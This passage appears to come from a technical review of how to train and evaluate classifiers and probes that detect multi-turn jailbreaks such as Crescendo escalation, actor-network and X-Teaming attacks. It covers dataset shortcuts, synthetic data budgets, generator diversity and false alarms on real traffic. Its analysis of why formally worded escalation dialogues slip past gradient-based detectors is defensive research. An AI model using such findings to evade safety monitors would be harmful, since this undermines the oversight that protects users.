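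David and colleagues found a similar drop, from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, with 29 datasets and five probe designs, before they added any typing errors. On the seven datasets that contained both classes, the last-token probe caught only 38.9% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, even with a new threshold for each dataset. Both studies come from the security company Zenity and share an author, so this is not independent confirmation.

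For escalation dialogues, the builder should hold out a whole generator family. When Fomin held out AdvBench and HarmBench separately, the probe's accuracy on the two was 71.1%. When he held out both at once, it fell to 44.6%, because training on one had helped the probe recognise the other. Two gradual-escalation pipelines could likewise help a classifier recognise each other's dialogues, even if their attacker models differ. The held-out dialogues should also have new goals, for the same reason that Red Queen's actions need their own split.

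The test also needs harmless dialogues from a source that supplied no training data, and its labels should follow the same definition of harm as the training labels. A classifier trained to detect harmful replies will appear to fail on a dataset that labels every attempt to elicit such replies as positive, even if the classifier has learned no shortcuts.

A poor result on a held-out generator does not identify the cause, since the new generator can differ in style, subject, type of attack or labelling. A classifier may also do well by relying on an artifact that all the generators share. If every attacker model writes long, polite messages, a classifier can use length and politeness to detect attacks from the held-out generator and still miss attacks written by humans.

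### Tracing the shortcuts

To find out which features depended on particular datasets, Fomin used the probe's weights from the held-out runs. A linear probe gives every feature a weight w, and training it again without dataset i produces a new weight w₋ᵢ. The retention score is the smallest ratio between the new weights and the original:

r = minᵢ (w₋ᵢ / w)

Suppose a feature has a weight of 0.8 when the probe trains on all the data, and weights of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.10 when each of three datasets is left out in turn. Dividing these by 0.8 gives 0.875, 0.9375 and 0.125, and the retention score is the lowest ratio, 0.125. The feature matters little without the third dataset. A score near 1 means the weight is stable, and a negative score means the feature points to the opposite label when a dataset is left out.

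Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its score was 0.5 or lower. By this standard, shortcuts made up 28% of the 50 features with the largest weights for Llama 3.1 8B and 44% for Gemma 3 27B. The share depends heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, it would be 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

A low score does not always mean a feature is an artifact. If only one dataset contains a certain type of attack, a feature that correctly detects that type will lose most of its weight when the dataset is left out. Because the score uses the minimum, adding datasets to the comparison can lower it but never raise it. Builders should look at examples that activate a low-scoring feature before deciding it is unrelated to harm.

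Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were much more active on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so a simple comparison of the two classes would have missed them. One of the six kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was left out.

Removing the 14 shortcut features barely changed the average AUROC on held-out datasets that contained both classes, from 0.867 to 0.866, because other features supplied similar information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts caused the drop.

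To erase information about dataset identity, Fomin removed the 16 directions in Llama's activations that best distinguished the datasets. The probe's average accuracy on held-out data fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions lowered it by 0.02 points. The effect of removing the distinguishing directions ranged from a gain of 21 points on one dataset to a loss of 34 on another. Some of the information that identifies a dataset apparently also helps the probe identify attacks, so a builder cannot simply delete it.

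Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including giving small datasets more weight, balancing the classes, and adversarial training, which penalises a classifier for using information that reveals which dataset a prompt came from. The best one, which removed the shortcut features from Gemma's probe, improved held-out performance by 0.7 points. Fomin did not search exhaustively for the best settings, so some of these methods might do better with more tuning. All seven used the same collection of prompts, and none added examples from a new source.

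## Diversifying the generators

Fomin's remedies all reused the same prompts and barely helped. A builder can instead change what goes into the dataset by adding new kinds of dialogue, using several attacker models, rewriting or translating the output, training the simulated user on human conversations, or collecting the classifier's mistakes and training on them.

These methods add two kinds of variety. Surface variety is the same conversation in different words, such as a paraphrase, a translation or a second attacker model's version of the same plan. Content variety comes from a different conversation, with another goal, tactic or way for the harm to arise. Content variety has done better in most of the available measurements, but these come mainly from activation probes on short conversations, and few involve escalation.

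### Adding kinds of dialogue

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyber attacks and concluded that broad generalisation requires both a suitable probe design and training data from diverse distributions. The attacks in their training data were short requests that security experts had collected and synthetic conversations that escalate over several turns. The harmless data consisted of ordinary traffic, short security questions that resemble attacks, and synthetic multi-turn conversations about security that never turn malicious.

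The paper's main results do not show what happens without any one of these kinds, but they do show the effect of adding another. The researchers retrained one probe with very long prompts, in which a short request accompanies a huge amount of program code:

| Test result | Without long training prompts | With long training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Long attacks missed | 87.9% | 1.3% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 35.9% | 29.3% |
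| Attacks rewritten as narratives missed | 43.4% | 35.5% |
| Long harmless prompts flagged | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Multi-turn hard negatives flagged | 3.3% | 4.9% |

The long prompts nearly eliminated the misses on long attacks and helped much less elsewhere. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 259 multi-turn attacks and 61 multi-turn hard negatives, in which case the probe would have missed 76 attacks instead of 93 and raised three false alarms instead of two. Each version of the probe also had its own threshold, which may account for some of these small changes.

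Changing the probe's design can be cheaper than adding new data. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. A probe that scores a sliding window of ten tokens and takes the highest score missed only 3.0% of the long attacks, even though it was trained without any long prompts.

Multi-turn attacks remained difficult to classify even though the training data included escalation dialogues and matching hard negatives. Every probe that flagged fewer than 15% of the multi-turn hard negatives missed at least 20% of the multi-turn attacks. The two probes that missed the fewest attacks, 2.7% and 5.4%, flagged 70% and 75% of the hard negatives, respectively. All the test sets differed in distribution from the training data, so training on some escalation dialogues evidently wasn't enough for the probes to classify others reliably.

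### What determines how much data a probe needs

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) compared probes for three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. The evaluation used 6,462 conversations from 14 datasets, four for each of the first two concepts and six for instruction-following.

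Four language models generated the training data. For each concept, each model wrote 600 labelled conversations from a general prompt, which contained only a definition and an example, and another 600 from a detailed prompt, which also described the kinds of conversation in the evaluation datasets. Checkervarty trained probes on between 10 and 590 of these conversations, usually with eight random samples at each size, and repeated this on four monitored models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

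To compare the resulting learning curves, Checkervarty fitted each one with the same formula:

AUROC(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

Here n is the number of training conversations, L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches, and k sets how steeply it rises. When n equals m, the fraction is one half, so m is the number of conversations at which the probe has made half its eventual gain. The median m was 22 for high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instruction-following.

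Across 383 curves, the concept and the evaluation dataset together explained 42% to 45% of the variance in log m. The generator explained 3% to 5%, the monitored model 1% to 2%, and the level of detail in the prompt almost nothing. About half of the variance remained unexplained, and much of that came from the random choice of training conversations. For instruction-following alone, the generator explained 22% to 25%, about as much as the evaluation dataset.

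To find out why instruction-following needed so much more data, Checkervarty treated each evaluation dataset as one kind of conversation. For instruction-following, the kinds include refusing a harmless question, contradicting a document that the user supplied, and answering an earlier question again. For harmful replies, they include bad advice about a personal dilemma and an AI system's decision to sacrifice people's welfare for revenue. For each kind, a further experiment compared training on only that kind, on a mixture of all kinds, and on the mixture without that kind.

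The table gives medians for the machine-written data:

| Concept | m, right kind only | m, mixture | R | Gain kept without the right kind | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 7 | 8 | 1.2 | 95% | 0.98 |
| Harmful reply | 7 | 18 | 2.1 | 90% | 0.86 |
| Instruction-following | 11 | 117 | 5.3 | 67% | 0.80 |

R is m for the mixture divided by m for the right kind alone. It is 1 if all kinds are equally useful, and equals the number of kinds if only the right kind helps. The table shows the median of the individual ratios, not the ratio of the two medians. T is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others.

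For every concept, a probe therefore needed only about ten conversations of the right kind to make half of its gain. The concepts differed in how much a probe could learn from other kinds of conversation. Checkervarty attributes 79% of the gap between instruction-following and the other two concepts to this difference in coverage, or 66% when the training conversations come from the same sources as the tests.

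The number of kinds, six for instruction-following and four for high-stakes conversation, does not explain the result. The four kinds of high-stakes conversation range from operation notes to an agent's use of software tools, and they look as different from one another as the six kinds of instruction-following do. Yet a probe trained on one recognised the others almost perfectly. A builder can't tell by looking at two generator families whether training a classifier on one will prepare it for the other, and has to measure it.

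The study covered only three concepts, so its finding may not extend to others. For a third of the curves that showed a gain, the uncertainty in m spans more than a factor of ten. Checkervarty also used between 290 and 1,908 labelled conversations from the test sources to decide when to stop training each probe. A builder without such conversations might need more generated data than the study suggests.

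### A budget for four generator families

Checkervarty suggests estimating R from T, which a builder can calculate from generated data alone:

R = 1 + 2 · (K − 1) · (1 − T)

K is the number of kinds. If a probe trained on one kind recognises the others perfectly, T is 1 and so is R. If it does no better than chance, T is 0.5 and R equals K. The formula is a straight line between these two points. Its predictions were within a factor of two of the measured R for 12 of 14 datasets with conversations from the test sources, and for 8 of 13 with generated conversations.

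A builder might apply the formula to four generator families (gradual escalation, actor networks, concealed intent and role-play), setting K = 4. This goes beyond what Checkervarty tested, because its K counts kinds of conversation, and two generator families can produce much the same kind. T could plausibly be 0.86, the median for harmful replies, or more pessimistically 0.60, close to the 0.59 that Checkervarty measured for instruction-following on conversations from the test sources.

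With T = 0.86, R is 1 + 2 · 3 · 0.14 = 1.84. A single kind needed 7 to 17 conversations to reach half the gain, so the mixture would need 1.84 times as many, or 13 to 31. With T = 0.60, R is 3.4 and the mixture would need 24 to 58.

Half the gain is not the plateau, however. According to the fitted formula, a probe reaches 90% of its gain when n = m · 9^(1/k), so the cost depends on how steep the curve is:

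| | T = 0.86 | T = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the gain | 13 to 31 | 24 to 58 |
| 90% of the gain, if k = 2 | 39 to 94 | 71 to 173 |
| 90% of the gain, if k = 1 | 116 to 282 | 214 to 520 |

These totals cover the whole training set, including the harmless dialogues. They are far smaller than the 98,626 conversations of Hu and colleagues, but they are best treated as minimums. Checkervarty did not test escalation dialogues and cut every conversation off at 1,024 tokens, which is less than three exchanges at the message lengths in *LLM Roleplay*. The results also come from small probes, and a text classifier with hundreds of millions of trainable parameters may need far more examples.

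T also tends to be too high on generated data, which makes the budget too small. For instruction-following, T was 0.80 on generated conversations and 0.59 on conversations from the test sources. A T of 0.80 predicts an R of about 3, but the measured median across the datasets was 6.3.

Measuring T for generator families requires both attacks and harmless dialogues from each family, and Red Queen supplies only attacks. If a builder pairs every family's attacks with the same ordinary chat logs, a probe trained on one family can do well on the others just by recognising the logs. T will then be close to 1 even if nothing the probe learned about attacks carries over to other families. Each family's pipeline should therefore also produce the harmless dialogues that are paired with its attacks.

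More training examples cannot make up for poor ones. Probes trained on the right kind of conversation from the test sources approached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, but those trained on generated conversations of the same kind levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96. For harmful replies, 80 conversations from the test sources produced an average AUROC of 0.928, while 590 generated ones reached at most 0.907. The test sources include some machine-written text, so the advantage comes from matching the test data and not necessarily from human writing.

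### Using several attacker models

The generator's small share of the variance might suggest that any model will do. But a generator that is good for one concept and bad for another can have almost no effect on average. The table shows the AUROC that Checkervarty obtained with each generator's detailed-prompt data:

| Generator | High-stakes, 590 examples | Harmful reply, 590 | Instruction, 590 | Instruction, 80 |
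|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.948 | 0.857 | 0.879 | 0.803 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.928 | 0.907 | 0.932 | 0.724 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.926 | 0.896 | 0.841 | 0.695 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra 550B | 0.931 | 0.905 | 0.710 | 0.602 |

Llama was the best generator for high-stakes situations and the worst for harmful replies. For instruction-following, DeepSeek was best with 590 examples but clearly behind Llama with 80, and Nemotron was the worst in both cases. A builder can't choose a generator from its results on another task or with a different amount of data.

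Combining generators avoids having to choose one, but it does not always help. Checkervarty took a set of 50 general-prompt conversations from each of the four models and merged the sets in every possible combination. For high-stakes situations, the average AUROC rose from 0.838 with one generator to 0.939 with all four. The merged set was also four times as large, but size alone probably does not explain the gain, because no single generator exceeded 0.900 even with 590 general-prompt conversations.

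Merging made little difference for harmful replies, where all the combinations scored within 0.044 of one another. For instruction-following, the four-generator set did worse than Llama's data alone on four of the six evaluation datasets. Llama's general-prompt data was far better than the others' at small sizes, so the other three models' data probably diluted it. Results were similar with larger sets. Merging sets of 600 improved the high-stakes score from 0.884 to 0.933 and left the instruction-following score almost unchanged.

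For instruction-following, describing the content in the prompt had a larger effect than adding generators. With 590 examples, switching from the general to the detailed prompt raised the AUROC by 0.14 to 0.18 for three of the four models and by 0.03 for Nemotron. The improvement was 0.03 to 0.11 for high-stakes situations and at most 0.03 for harmful replies, where the general prompt already worked well. This comparison is the clearest evidence for content variety because the model and the number of examples stay the same. Builders may see smaller improvements, because Checkervarty wrote the detailed prompts knowing how the evaluation datasets were constructed.

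Generating escalation dialogues with several attacker models is still useful because it keeps a classifier from treating one model's habits as a sign of an attack. It does not remove habits that all the models share, and each model also has to write some of the harmless dialogues.

### Rewriting and translating the dialogues

Rewriting is an easy way to add surface variety. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's researchers translated and paraphrased their synthetic data, varied the system prompts, applied known jailbreak techniques, and combined these transformations. They also had a model write new attacks from descriptions of known techniques. For multi-turn attacks, the model wrote a template, and further model calls filled it in.

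In a separate experiment, the researchers varied the number of transformations while using only a quarter of the training data. At a fixed false-positive rate, classifiers trained with more transformations generally caught more attacks. The paper shows this trend in a graph but doesn't give numbers for it in the text.

The same researchers built a test of 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques and transformations absent from the training data. A Claude model blocked 95% of the attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. However, all the attempts were aimed at the same ten questions about chemical weapons, a subject that the training data was written to cover. The test therefore shows that the classifiers could recognise familiar content in new forms, but not how they would handle new content.

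Human attackers also tested the classifiers. An estimated 183 active participants spent about 4,700 hours attacking an early version, some of them through gradual escalation. None of their 113 reports answered all ten target questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. This is good evidence that a classifier trained largely on machine-written attacks can stop human ones, but the early version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

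A later version reduced the refusal rate to about 1.7% and blocked more of a sample of the participants' prompts, but the participants had not written those prompts to defeat this version. The researchers had also expanded the description of harmless content, recalibrated the thresholds and added transformations, so they cannot attribute the improvement to any one change. The 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, had fewer serious vulnerabilities per query, but it also reads the whole conversation, which may be the reason.

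Removing examples with an obvious surface pattern seems to help little. Checkervarty tried deleting the examples that a word-counting classifier could label most easily and, separately, rebalancing the mix of conversation shapes. Over 1,080 training runs, deletion changed the AUROC by −0.0001 and rebalancing changed it by +0.0021, both well within the margin of error. However, many examples in these datasets were paired with a slightly edited version of the opposite class. Such pairs already make individual words less useful to a classifier, so filtering could still matter for data without them.

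A further limit of rewriting is that it doesn't change how an escalation dialogue unfolds. A paraphrased Crescendo conversation still escalates at the same pace and ends at the same point, and a translated actor-network dialogue still follows the route a model generated in English. As in a rewriting test, the builder should rewrite attacks and harmless dialogues in the same way and keep all versions of a dialogue on the same side of the train-test split.

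### Training the simulated user on human conversations

A more direct remedy for the differences between human and machine-written user turns could be to train the simulated user on what people write. Chen and colleagues did this for *TRACER* with 8,040 real customer-service conversations. In the first stage, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to imitate the customers' messages. It also learned to estimate the customer's interest at each turn, using ratings that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had added.

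In the second stage, the model held whole conversations with an assistant and received a reward for behaving like the real customer. Part of the reward depended on the final level of interest, and part on how interest developed. The researchers compared conversations by aligning their interest ratings while allowing for differences in pace. For example, if a real customer's ratings run 1, 2, 3 and the simulated customer's run 1, 1, 2, 3, both simulated 1s are matched to the real 1 and the difference is zero, although the reward includes a separate penalty for the extra turn.

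Human judges then saw pairs of conversations and tried to identify the real customer. The table also shows how often the customers gave their contact details, which counted as a successful sale:

| Customer | Real customer identified | Gave contact details |
|---|---|---|
| Real customers | – | 51.2% |
| General-purpose models | over 98% | 5.8% to 79.7% |
| After the first stage only | 61.8% | 12.2% |
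| *TRACER*, both stages | 49.5% | 50.5% |

Judges, who would be right half the time by guessing, could not distinguish *TRACER* from real customers. The version trained only by imitation was already hard to recognise but behaved very differently from real customers, who gave their contact details four times as often. Imitation thus reproduced customers' wording much better than their decisions. The second training stage corrected most of the difference in behaviour and also made the conversations harder to identify as machine-generated.

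An attacker model trained this way might learn when people give up, rephrase or change direction after a refusal, which a fixed escalation plan does not capture. But Chen and colleagues studied customers and tested neither a harm classifier nor an automatic detector of machine-written text, so a classifier could still find differences that the judges overlooked.

The larger obstacle is a lack of suitable data. *TRACER* had 15 times as many training conversations as MHJ contains, and its conversations included the assistant's replies, which MHJ lacks. Training an attacker model on MHJ would also make MHJ unsuitable as an independent test. A builder could instead use a simulator trained on ordinary users' conversations, such as UserLM, to write both the attacks and the harmless dialogues. This might make the wording more human while keeping MHJ's human attacks available for testing, but the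 simulator would not have learned how people persist with an attack.

### Retraining on the classifier's errors

The remaining method uses an attacker model to look for the classifier's mistakes. In Checkervarty's version, each probe starts with 50 general-prompt conversations. An attacker model writes conversations that the probe might mislabel, in both directions, and GPT-5.1 judges them. When the judge confidently disagrees with the probe, Checkervarty adds the conversation to the training data with the judge's label, along with a slightly edited version that has the opposite label. Checkervarty then trains a new probe and repeats the process for ten rounds.

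In one set of runs, the attacker and the judge knew only the concept. In the other, they also received the description of the evaluation datasets. The table shows the average AUROC over four attacker models:

| Concept | Start | After ten rounds, concept only | After ten rounds, kinds described | Best prompted data, 590 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.850 | 0.859 | 0.902 | 0.948 |
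| Harmful reply | 0.876 | 0.888 | 0.878 | 0.907 |
| Instruction-following | 0.742 | 0.785 | 0.867 | 0.932 |

When the attacker was told which kinds of conversation to write, the ten rounds added 0.05 for high-stakes situations, less than 0.01 for harmful replies and 0.12 for instruction-following. No run finished above the best prompted data for its concept. For high-stakes situations and instruction-following, most of the improvement depended on giving the attacker this information, which again suggests that content matters more than adversarial pressure.

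The method also requires many attempts, about 1,500 for each type of error over ten rounds. For instruction-following, about 250 conversations from the red-teaming rounds were roughly as useful as 170 to 350 from a detailed prompt.

Retraining on errors can make a classifier worse. When Checkervarty pooled the conversations that two or three attackers had found without being given a description of the kinds, the high-stakes AUROC fell by 0.05 and 0.12 compared with the starting data. Training on a collection of unusual mistakes may distort how a probe classifies ordinary cases.

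The judge's mistakes also accumulate in this data. Suppose a probe mislabels 50 of 1,000 conversations and the judge mislabels 20 others. They disagree on 70 conversations, and the judge is wrong about 20 of these, or 29%, even though its overall error rate is 2%. Accepting only confident verdicts helps, but it doesn't catch the mistakes the judge is confident about. A builder should have people check the disagreements before adding them to the training data.

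*MultiBreak* applies a similar loop to the attacker model instead of the classifier. Song and colleagues collected 3,010 harmful goals from existing datasets and used fine-tuned models to write a sequence of user turns for each goal. Several target and judge models assessed the results, another model rewrote uncertain cases, and the accepted dialogues became training data for the next round. A goal left the pool once it had an accepted dialogue, so later rounds concentrated on the remaining goals.

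This rule makes the content more varied because the loop can't keep producing dialogues for the easiest goals. The final dataset has 10,389 dialogues for 2,665 distinct goals, about four per goal, whereas Red Queen repeats each action in 40 templates. The pipeline also chooses the number of turns at random, from two to six, before writing a dialogue. This weakens the link between length and difficulty that early stopping creates, although the success filter may restore some of it. Like other filtered datasets, this one omits goals for which no attempt succeeded.

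The labels need checking before anyone trains a classifier on them. Song and colleagues compared their automated judges' verdicts with human assessments of replies from five target models. Llama Guard's verdicts matched the human ones 77% to 93% of the time, depending on the target, and a GPT judge's matched 13% to 91% of the time. The paper's main experiments measure how chatbots respond to the dialogues and do not train a harm classifier, so they do not show whether this variety improves detection.

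*MultiBreak* also creates a problem for testing on human attacks. Its starting material includes dialogues from MHJ, and the pipeline carries the starting dialogues into the final dataset, so some of MHJ's human attacks may be in *MultiBreak*. A builder who trains on *MultiBreak* and tests on MHJ has to remove the shared dialogues and goals first. Even then, MHJ would not be a fully independent test, because *MultiBreak*'s attacker models may have been trained on MHJ dialogues and learned from their wording.

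## Measuring the classifier on human attacks and real conversations

A classifier trained on a generator's dialogues may detect that generator's attacks more easily than human ones, because it can recognise the generator's habits as well as the harm. A detector built without those dialogues has no such advantage, and in one direct comparison the machine-written attacks were harder to detect than the human ones, contrary to a common claim. A classifier's recall on generated dialogues therefore can't be assumed to be an upper limit on its recall in deployment.

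The claim may come partly from the work of Li and colleagues, whose red-teamers wrote the human attacks in MHJ. Against three open defences, the red-teamers' success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. But the automated attacks used single prompts, and the experiment measured how often an attack got past a chatbot's defences, not how often a classifier recognised it.

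The same experiment gives a good reason to test on human attacks anyway. One defence had resisted automated attacks better than another, but the red-teamers broke it more often. However, its automated results came from a different paper with a different setup. The ranking of two classifiers could reverse in the same way, so a builder who chooses by score on generated dialogues may pick the wrong one.

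### A detector that learned from neither kind of attack

Sheta and colleagues tested human and machine-written attacks with the same detector, against the same harmless conversations. They adapted GradSafe, an existing method for single prompts that uses a model's gradients. A gradient describes how each of the model's weights would have to change to make a given output more likely. GradSafe scores a text in four steps:

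1. It adds a short agreeing reply, such as "Sure", after the user's text.
2. It computes the gradient for that reply.
3. It keeps only the part of the gradient that belongs to a small set of weights, chosen because they best separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.
4. It compares the result with a reference direction, the average gradient for a set of known unsafe prompts.

The score is the cosine similarity between the two directions:

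S(x) = cos(g(x), g_unsafe)

Here g(x) is the gradient for text x, and g_unsafe is the reference direction. A score of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

Sheta and colleagues apply the detector to conversations by scoring a sliding window of up to W user turns and keeping the highest score. In a conversation with five user turns and W = 3, the windows cover turn 1, turns 1–2, turns 1–3, turns 2–4 and turns 3–5. Another version joins all the user turns and scores them once. The detector ignores the assistant's replies because it is meant to act before the chatbot answers.

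The reference direction comes from single unsafe prompts, so neither MHJ nor Crescendo supplied any of it. The table gives the AUROC for each group of attacks against 2,000 WildChat conversations, with Llama 3.1 8B as the model that supplies the gradients:

| Attacks | Number | One-turn windows | Three-turn windows | All turns joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (MHJ) | 537 | 0.810 | 0.761 | 0.738 |
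| Human, hidden-intention tactic only | 109 | 0.801 | 0.754 | – |
| Successful Crescendo dialogues | 149 | 0.502 | 0.305 | 0.316 |

With one-turn windows, the detector ranks a human attack above a WildChat conversation 81% of the time. It ranks a successful Crescendo dialogue above one 50% of the time, which is chance. With longer windows, it usually ranks the Crescendo attack below the ordinary conversation. Reversing the scores would not help, because the rate for human attacks would fall from 76.1% to 23.9%.

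Llama Guard 3 also had a higher AUROC on the human attacks (0.45) than on the Crescendo dialogues (0.15), using three-turn windows. It too received only the user's turns, which is not how its developers intended it to be used, so these figures don't measure its usual performance.

### Why the machine-written attacks were harder

After reading the successful Crescendo dialogues, Sheta and colleagues suggest four reasons for the low scores. The attacker's turns use neutral, formal language, without the commands and typical jailbreak phrases that the reference direction captures. The harmful content usually appears in the assistant's reply, which the detector does not read. The harmless early turns dilute any signal in the later ones. Finally, real WildChat conversations can be emotional or look adversarial, so they may produce a stronger signal than a polished attack.

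Dilution cannot explain the result for one-turn windows, because they contain no other turns. The formal language and the missing replies are better candidates. If the language is responsible, polished wording makes attacks easier for a classifier trained on polished attacks to catch, but harder for a detector suited to blunt ones.

The 51 failed Crescendo runs support part of this explanation. No transcript survived for them, so the full set of 200 attempts contains only the original harmful objective in their place, written as a single prompt. Including them raises the AUROC for one-turn windows from 0.502 to 0.586. Because AUROC is an average over attacks, the figure for the 51 prompts alone follows from these two:

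(200 × 0.5856 − 149 × 0.5018) / 51 ≈ 0.83

The detector therefore recognises a plainly stated objective about as well as it recognises a human attack, but fails when an attacker model turns similar objectives into a conversation. Sheta and colleagues rightly base their conclusions on the 149 real dialogues. Keeping the other 51 in a benchmark without disclosing it would overstate how well the detector finds escalation.

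Two other explanations fit the numbers less well. One is that the gap comes from the difference in tactics, since most of the human attacks do not use gradual escalation. However, the 109 human attacks labelled "hidden intention streamline", the tactic that builds up a harmful request over several turns, score 0.801, almost the same as the other human attacks.

Length could also explain the gradient, because a detector that keeps the highest window score gives a long conversation more chances to score high. Sheta and colleagues matched the WildChat sample to the lengths of the human attacks, so 63% of its conversations have at least four user turns, while the median Crescendo dialogue has three. However, the gap between human and Crescendo attacks is even larger when all the turns are joined into one window per conversation. The number of windows therefore cannot be the main cause, though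 length could still affect the gradient in other ways.

The comparison covers only one machine generator with one attacker model. The human attacks had succeeded against specially defended versions of Llama 3 8B, while the Crescendo attacks had succeeded against the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, so the two groups faced different obstacles. When Sheta and colleagues repeated the human half of the test with Qwen2.5 7B supplying the gradients, every version of the detector scored between 0.55 and 0.59, close to chance, but they did not run the Crescendo dialogues on Qwen. The comparison refutes the claim that machine-written attacks are always easier, but it does not establish that they are usually harder.

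### Transfer between attack frameworks

Husieva and Alvarez studied the case where the generator does supply the training data. They also used Llama 3.1 8B and Crescendo, along with two other models and two other generators. Those generators were the actor-network method and X-Teaming, in which several agents plan the attack before carrying it out. Crescendo was one of the two generators whose attacks were easiest to separate from harmless dialogues.

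This is compatible with the chance-level result of Sheta and colleagues because the studies differ in three ways. Husieva and Alvarez's method learned what to look for from Crescendo dialogues instead of single prompts. Their model processed the assistant's replies as well as the user's turns. Their harmless dialogues came from a generator, whereas the WildChat conversations are real. Husieva and Alvarez tested the first difference separately. On the same multi-turn attacks, their method separated harmful from harmless conversations better overall when it had learned from dialogues than when it had learned from single prompts. Neither study isolated the effect of the other two differences on Crescendo dialogues.

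The method is simple. For each generator, the researchers averaged the activations at the end of the user's final message, separately for harmful and harmless dialogues, and subtracted one average from the other:

v = (average over harmful dialogues) − (average over harmless dialogues)

The result is a direction v, and a new dialogue with activation x gets the score v · x. To measure transfer, the researchers computed v from one generator's dialogues and used it to score another's.

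A direction generally worked best on the generator it came from. Transfer to other generators was moderate and uneven, and weakest to or from X-Teaming. The directions had low to moderate cosine similarity. Those from Crescendo and the actor-network method were the most alike, and the one from X-Teaming was nearly unrelated to either.

Moderate transfer is possible between rather different directions. Suppose, for example, that harmless dialogues have an activation of (0, 0), attacks from generator A have (3, 1), and attacks from generator B have (1, 3). The two directions are then (3, 1) and (1, 3), with a cosine similarity of 0.6. Generator A's direction gives its own attacks a score of 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10 and generator B's attacks a score of 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6. Both are above the harmless score of 0, but B's attacks have a smaller margin, so random variation between dialogues will push more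 of them below the threshold.

The moderator that Kuo and colleagues trained on known attacks fits this pattern, since it stopped most Crescendo attacks but few from X-Teaming. Success on one unfamiliar generator is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will succeed on another.

Two features of the study may make transfer look better than it is. GPT-4o played the attacker in all three frameworks, so a direction could carry over partly because the same model wrote every attack. The harmless test goals, which include why Napoleon invaded Russia and how to remove rust from a bicycle, also have little in common with the harmful ones, so a direction that responds to sensitive topics in general would do well. The training goals, by contrast, came in pairs on the same topic. Husieva and Alvarez used only machine-written attacks, so their results don't show how well any of these directions would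 detect attacks written by a human.

### A threshold that fails on real conversations

The choice of harmless conversations can change a detector's apparent quality even more than the choice of attacks. Sheta and colleagues scored the same 537 human attacks against two harmless sets. One was the WildChat sample, and the other consisted of 183 conversations that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written about subjects such as cooking, travel and hobbies. They chose the threshold that gave the best F1 with the synthetic conversations, then applied it to the real ones:

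| Detector version | Harmless conversations | AUROC | Flagged at the synthetic threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-turn windows | Synthetic | 0.984 | 8.74% |
| Three-turn windows | WildChat | 0.761 | 90.85% |
| All turns joined | Synthetic | 0.978 | 15.30% |
| All turns joined | WildChat | 0.738 | 90.65% |

The version with three-turn windows performs well on the synthetic benchmark but would flag most real conversations. Its F1 of 0.974 and 16 false alarms on the benchmark imply that it caught about 525 of the 537 attacks. At the same threshold, it would flag about 1,817 of the 2,000 WildChat conversations. If the attacks and the WildChat conversations were combined, roughly 22% of what it flagged would be attacks, compared with 21% if every conversation were flagged.

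Part of this failure comes from how the researchers chose the threshold. Attacks outnumber harmless conversations by almost three to one in the synthetic benchmark, so false alarms lower F1 only slightly, and the threshold that maximizes F1 is low. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms on WildChat but missed more attacks. However, AUROC does not depend on the threshold, and its fall from 0.984 to 0.761 shows that the scores of real conversations overlap far more with those of attacks.

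The synthetic conversations were also unusually easy. None covers an emotional or sensitive subject, and most have only two turns, while the human attacks average more than five. Sheta and colleagues say that both the clean content and the short length inflate the result. The experiment cannot separate the two effects or show how machine-written hard negatives would have affected the result.

The WildChat figures have the opposite problem. A manual check of the sample found jailbreak templates and other adversarial text, which the researchers left in and counted as harmless, so some of the false alarms are correct detections. But such conversations would have to make up most of WildChat to explain a false-alarm rate of 90%, which is implausible because moderation tools flag few of its messages.

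The researchers tried three simple repairs: subtracting the score of the surrounding context, removing directions that harmless conversations share, and building the reference direction from multi-turn attacks. None improved on the plain three-turn version, although the test of the multi-turn reference used only 20 attacks and 20 harmless conversations. The threshold from Llama also did not transfer to Qwen. When Qwen supplied the gradients, that threshold flagged between 39% and 83% of the WildChat conversations.

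### Ten attacks in 10,000 conversations

Even a threshold that suits real conversations can leave a detector unusable, because attacks are rare. The best version in the study, with one-turn windows, catches 51% of the human attacks when the threshold allows a false-positive rate of 10% on WildChat. Suppose a service has 10,000 conversations a day and 10 of them are attacks:

- Attacks caught: 10 × 0.51 ≈ 5
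- False alarms: 9,990 × 0.10 = 999

Only about one alarm in 200 comes from a real attack. If a reviewer needs two minutes for each alarm, reviewing the day's alarms takes more than 33 hours and finds five attacks. The classifier misses the other five.

For half of its alarms to be real, the detector would have to still catch five attacks while raising no more than five false alarms. That is a false-positive rate of 5 / 9,990, or 0.05%, which is 1/200 of the rate in the example. With a threshold strict enough to reach that rate, this detector would catch fewer than half of the attacks, and probably far fewer.

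### Thresholds set on real traffic

Rates that low are achievable. Cunningham and colleagues trained their classifiers on synthetic data but set the thresholds on WildChat, aiming in most cases for a refusal rate of 0.1%. On Anthropic's production traffic, the four systems they compared refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of queries. Moving from one set of real conversations to another thus lowered the rate by less than a factor of three.

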